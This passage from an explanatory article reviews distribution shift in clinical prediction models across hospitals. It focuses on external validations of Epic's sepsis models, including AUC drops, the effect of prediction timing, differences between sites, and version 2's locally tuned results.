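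The paper also estimates how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own. For creatinine at the children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the model trained on the six large databases. For an older database from the Boston hospital, anchor boosting roughly doubled the number of local patients needed to match it.

With a moderate number of local patients, the best approach was to keep the external model's trees and update the numbers in their leaves:

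new leaf value = d × old value + (1 − d) × value fitted to local patients

The weight d is between 0 and 1. This needs less data than learning new splits. The unchanged external model did best when there were very few local patients, and a purely local model did best when there were many. Bohlen and colleagues found much the same pattern, and also found that a simple local model needs far fewer patients than a complex one.

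Domain generalization methods for neural networks have a mixed record. *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025) tests readmission prediction across eICU institutions and reports AUCs of 0.513 for the basic network, 0.543 for DANN, 0.583 for IRM and 0.621 for its own method. The oracle, a reference model for what is achievable, reached 0.693. The basic network was barely better than guessing, which left a lot of room for improvement, and the comparison has no boosted trees. On TableShift, DANN and IRM did worse than a plain network. Londschien and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Rockenschaub and colleagues in which many such methods added little to simple baselines.

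### Why identical rows can mean different things

Hospitals differ in which patients they treat, what they measure and how they act on the results. Most of these differences involve both X-shift and Y|X-shift.

| Difference | Example | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix | Maasstad performs no heart surgery | X-shift if the table records the relevant facts; otherwise Y\|X-shift too |
| Measurement habits | Lactate is missing for 40% of stays in Boston and 0.3% in Dresden | Both |
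| Coding | One hospital records a diagnosis for milder cases | Both, if the diagnosis is a column |
| Treatment policy | One hospital starts vasopressors sooner | Both |
| Definition of the outcome | Sepsis defined by billing codes or by clinical criteria | Y\|X-shift |

An invented example shows how a difference in treatment policy can cause both X-shift and Y|X-shift. Two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are severely ill with a 40% risk of death and 900 have a 5% risk. The table records who receives vasopressors but not who is severely ill. One hospital gives the drug only to the 100 severely ill patients, so 40% of those receiving it die. The other also gives it to 100 milder cases. If the drug has no effect on their risk, 40 + 5 = 45 of its 200 treated patients die, or 22.5%. The share of patients on vasopressors is twice as high at the second hospital, which is X-shift.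 The death rate among those patients is also almost half as high, which is Y|X-shift.

The meaning of a test order also depends on a hospital's practice. An order for a lactate test is a sign of danger if doctors order it only when they are worried, but not if nearly every patient gets one. Bohlen and colleagues left out medications and treatment choices because these vary so much between hospitals. The values in a column can also change when a hospital buys a new monitor or record system, even if patients and doctors stay the same.

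If two hospitals define the outcome differently, a model trained on one definition will score badly on the other, even if patients fare the same at both.

There is little evidence on how much each type of shift contributes to real losses between hospitals. Zhang and colleagues used eICU hospitals in their intensive-care example, but it partly describes an age shift that they created because earlier work had found only limited losses there. The heart-failure case that Feng and colleagues decomposed compared groups of patients, not hospitals.

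Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara compared the hospitals' data and found that every pair of hospitals differed significantly. A causal-discovery algorithm suggested that the relationship between clinical measurements and death also varied between hospitals, partly through race. This variation is a sign of Y|X-shift, but the analysis doesn't measure how much either kind of shift lowered AUC.

### The Epic sepsis model

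Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, the largest supplier of electronic records to US hospitals, released a model to warn of sepsis. Epic developed the first version, a penalised logistic regression, on 405,000 patient encounters. The model recalculates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals have used it.

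*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

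Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the threshold was low and suited a rapid-response team willing to check many patients, and that attending doctors and nurses would want a higher one. It also said the analysis ignored the tuning hospitals should do before using the model, and that the model might have helped the 183 patients. Epic added in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* that customers can see the full formula and its inputs.

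The objection about the threshold is partly valid for the alert figures, but it doesn't apply to the AUC, which covers all thresholds. A higher threshold would also have missed even more cases. The point about the 183 patients is fair, though doctors would have had to find them among nearly 7,000 hospitalizations with alerts.

The definition of sepsis matters more. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition, based on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The fall from at least 0.76 to 0.63 therefore reflects both a move to another hospital and a change in which patients count as having sepsis.

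### Predictions before and after doctors act

A later Michigan study shows how much the timing of predictions matters. The researchers took the scores the model had already given to 77,000 adults, about 5% of whom had sepsis, and calculated its AUC for three sets of predictions. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives these results:

| Predictions counted | AUC |
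|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The researchers suspect the model was partly detecting that doctors already suspected an infection, since that is when patients get blood cultures and antibiotics. Predictions made after that point are more accurate but much less useful.

The hospital and patients are the same in all three rows, so distribution shift can't explain the fall from 0.87 to 0.53. A developer who counted late predictions could report a high AUC, and an outside team that excluded them could report a low one, even if the model worked identically in both places. Some of what looks like a failure to transfer may be a weakness the model already had before it was moved.

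### Differences between hospitals

A study by Lyons and colleagues is more informative about shift because it applied the first version of the Epic sepsis model to nine hospitals in one network, with over 800,000 encounters from 2020 to 2022. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. One explanation is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. If so, much of the variation could be X-shift, because hospitals with sicker patients have more rows that would be hard to classify at any hospital.

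*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the nine results separately. AUC ranges from 0.54 to 0.72 and the sepsis rate from 4.0% to 12.1%. The correlation between the two is −0.80, but it weakens to −0.21 when two hospitals with sepsis rates of about 12% and AUCs of 0.54 and 0.56 are excluded.

Patel and colleagues pool these hospitals with two Michigan studies and get an average AUC of 0.65. Nine of the 11 sites belong to one network, so this is not a national average.

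Their review also shows that Epic's models sometimes perform almost as well in outside studies as in Epic's own tests. The company's patient deterioration index has a pooled AUC of 0.79, against 0.80 in Epic's tests, and its readmission model has 0.70 against 0.73. The end-of-life model drops more, from 0.89 to 0.76. Two of the three outside studies of that model covered only cancer patients, who are presumably more alike in their risk of death and so harder to rank. In the third, on people aged 65 or over, the AUC was 0.82.

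*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model's first version caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window in two Houston emergency departments. The median warning time was zero minutes. The alerts were live throughout, so they may have prompted some of the blood cultures and antibiotics used to identify sepsis.

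### Version 2 and what deployment can't separate

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first.

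| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The first version's AUC at the same sites ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 had a higher AUC at every one. Version 2's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Version 2 therefore seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions.

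Performance varied between hospitals even after local tuning. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as one of 37 at Emory, so a hospital can't just copy another's threshold. The model did better where more cases began in the emergency department, possibly because infections patients arrive with are easier to recognise than those they develop during a complicated stay. Four health systems are too few to separate this explanation from differences in sepsis rates or hospital type.

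Watching a model in use also reveals problems that a benchmark of tidy past records can miss. Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour if a patient has no blood count, and laboratories differ in how quickly they provide one. The researchers had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases for this reason. Even at the best site, staff would have to handle about 21 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

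In version 2, Epic replaced the type of model, revised its design and added local tuning all at once. Wong, Currey and colleagues have no results for version 2 without local tuning, so they can't say how well it would transfer unchanged or how much of the improvement comes from boosted trees.

The alerts can also change which patients count as having sepsis. Under the study's definition, a patient has sepsis only if doctors order a culture and antibiotics and there are signs of organ damage. If an alert prompts those orders, it can count as correct for a patient who might otherwise not have met the definition. Only version 2 could gain in this way, because version 1 ran without triggering alerts during the study. But if an alert leads to treatment that prevents organ damage, the patient never meets the definition and the alert counts as false.

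Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after version 2 arrived, which is some reassurance. However, version 1 had already been raising alerts, so the earlier rates don't show what the rates would be without alerts.

### Change over years within a hospital

There is less evidence on how models perform at the same hospital in different years. *Augmenting Mortality Prediction in Critically Ill Adults With Medication Data* describes models that predict death in intensive care and reports a test of them on 4,878 University of North Carolina patients from a separate period. Every model did worse on these patients than on its original test set. A random forest held up best, with an AUC of 0.78, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. About 95% of these patients were in a medical unit, so a different mix of patients could explain part of the drop in performance.

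The first Epic model shows no clear decline at Michigan. Its AUC there was 0.63 in 2018 and 2019, and a later study covering November 2024 to March 2025 found AUCs of at least 0.65 at all four health systems, including Michigan. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so small changes mean little, but the model's poor performance at Michigan evidently didn't develop gradually over those years.

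Abrupt changes can also happen within one hospital. The Boston hospital behind MIMIC switched record systems in 2008, and Londschien and colleagues treat its records from before and after the switch as separate databases. COVID-19 was another sudden change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the number of alerts before and during the pandemic. Hospitals can count alerts without waiting for outcomes, but a rise could mean that more patients have sepsis or that patients with another illness now resemble those who do. To tell these apart, hospitals have to check which flagged patients had sepsis.
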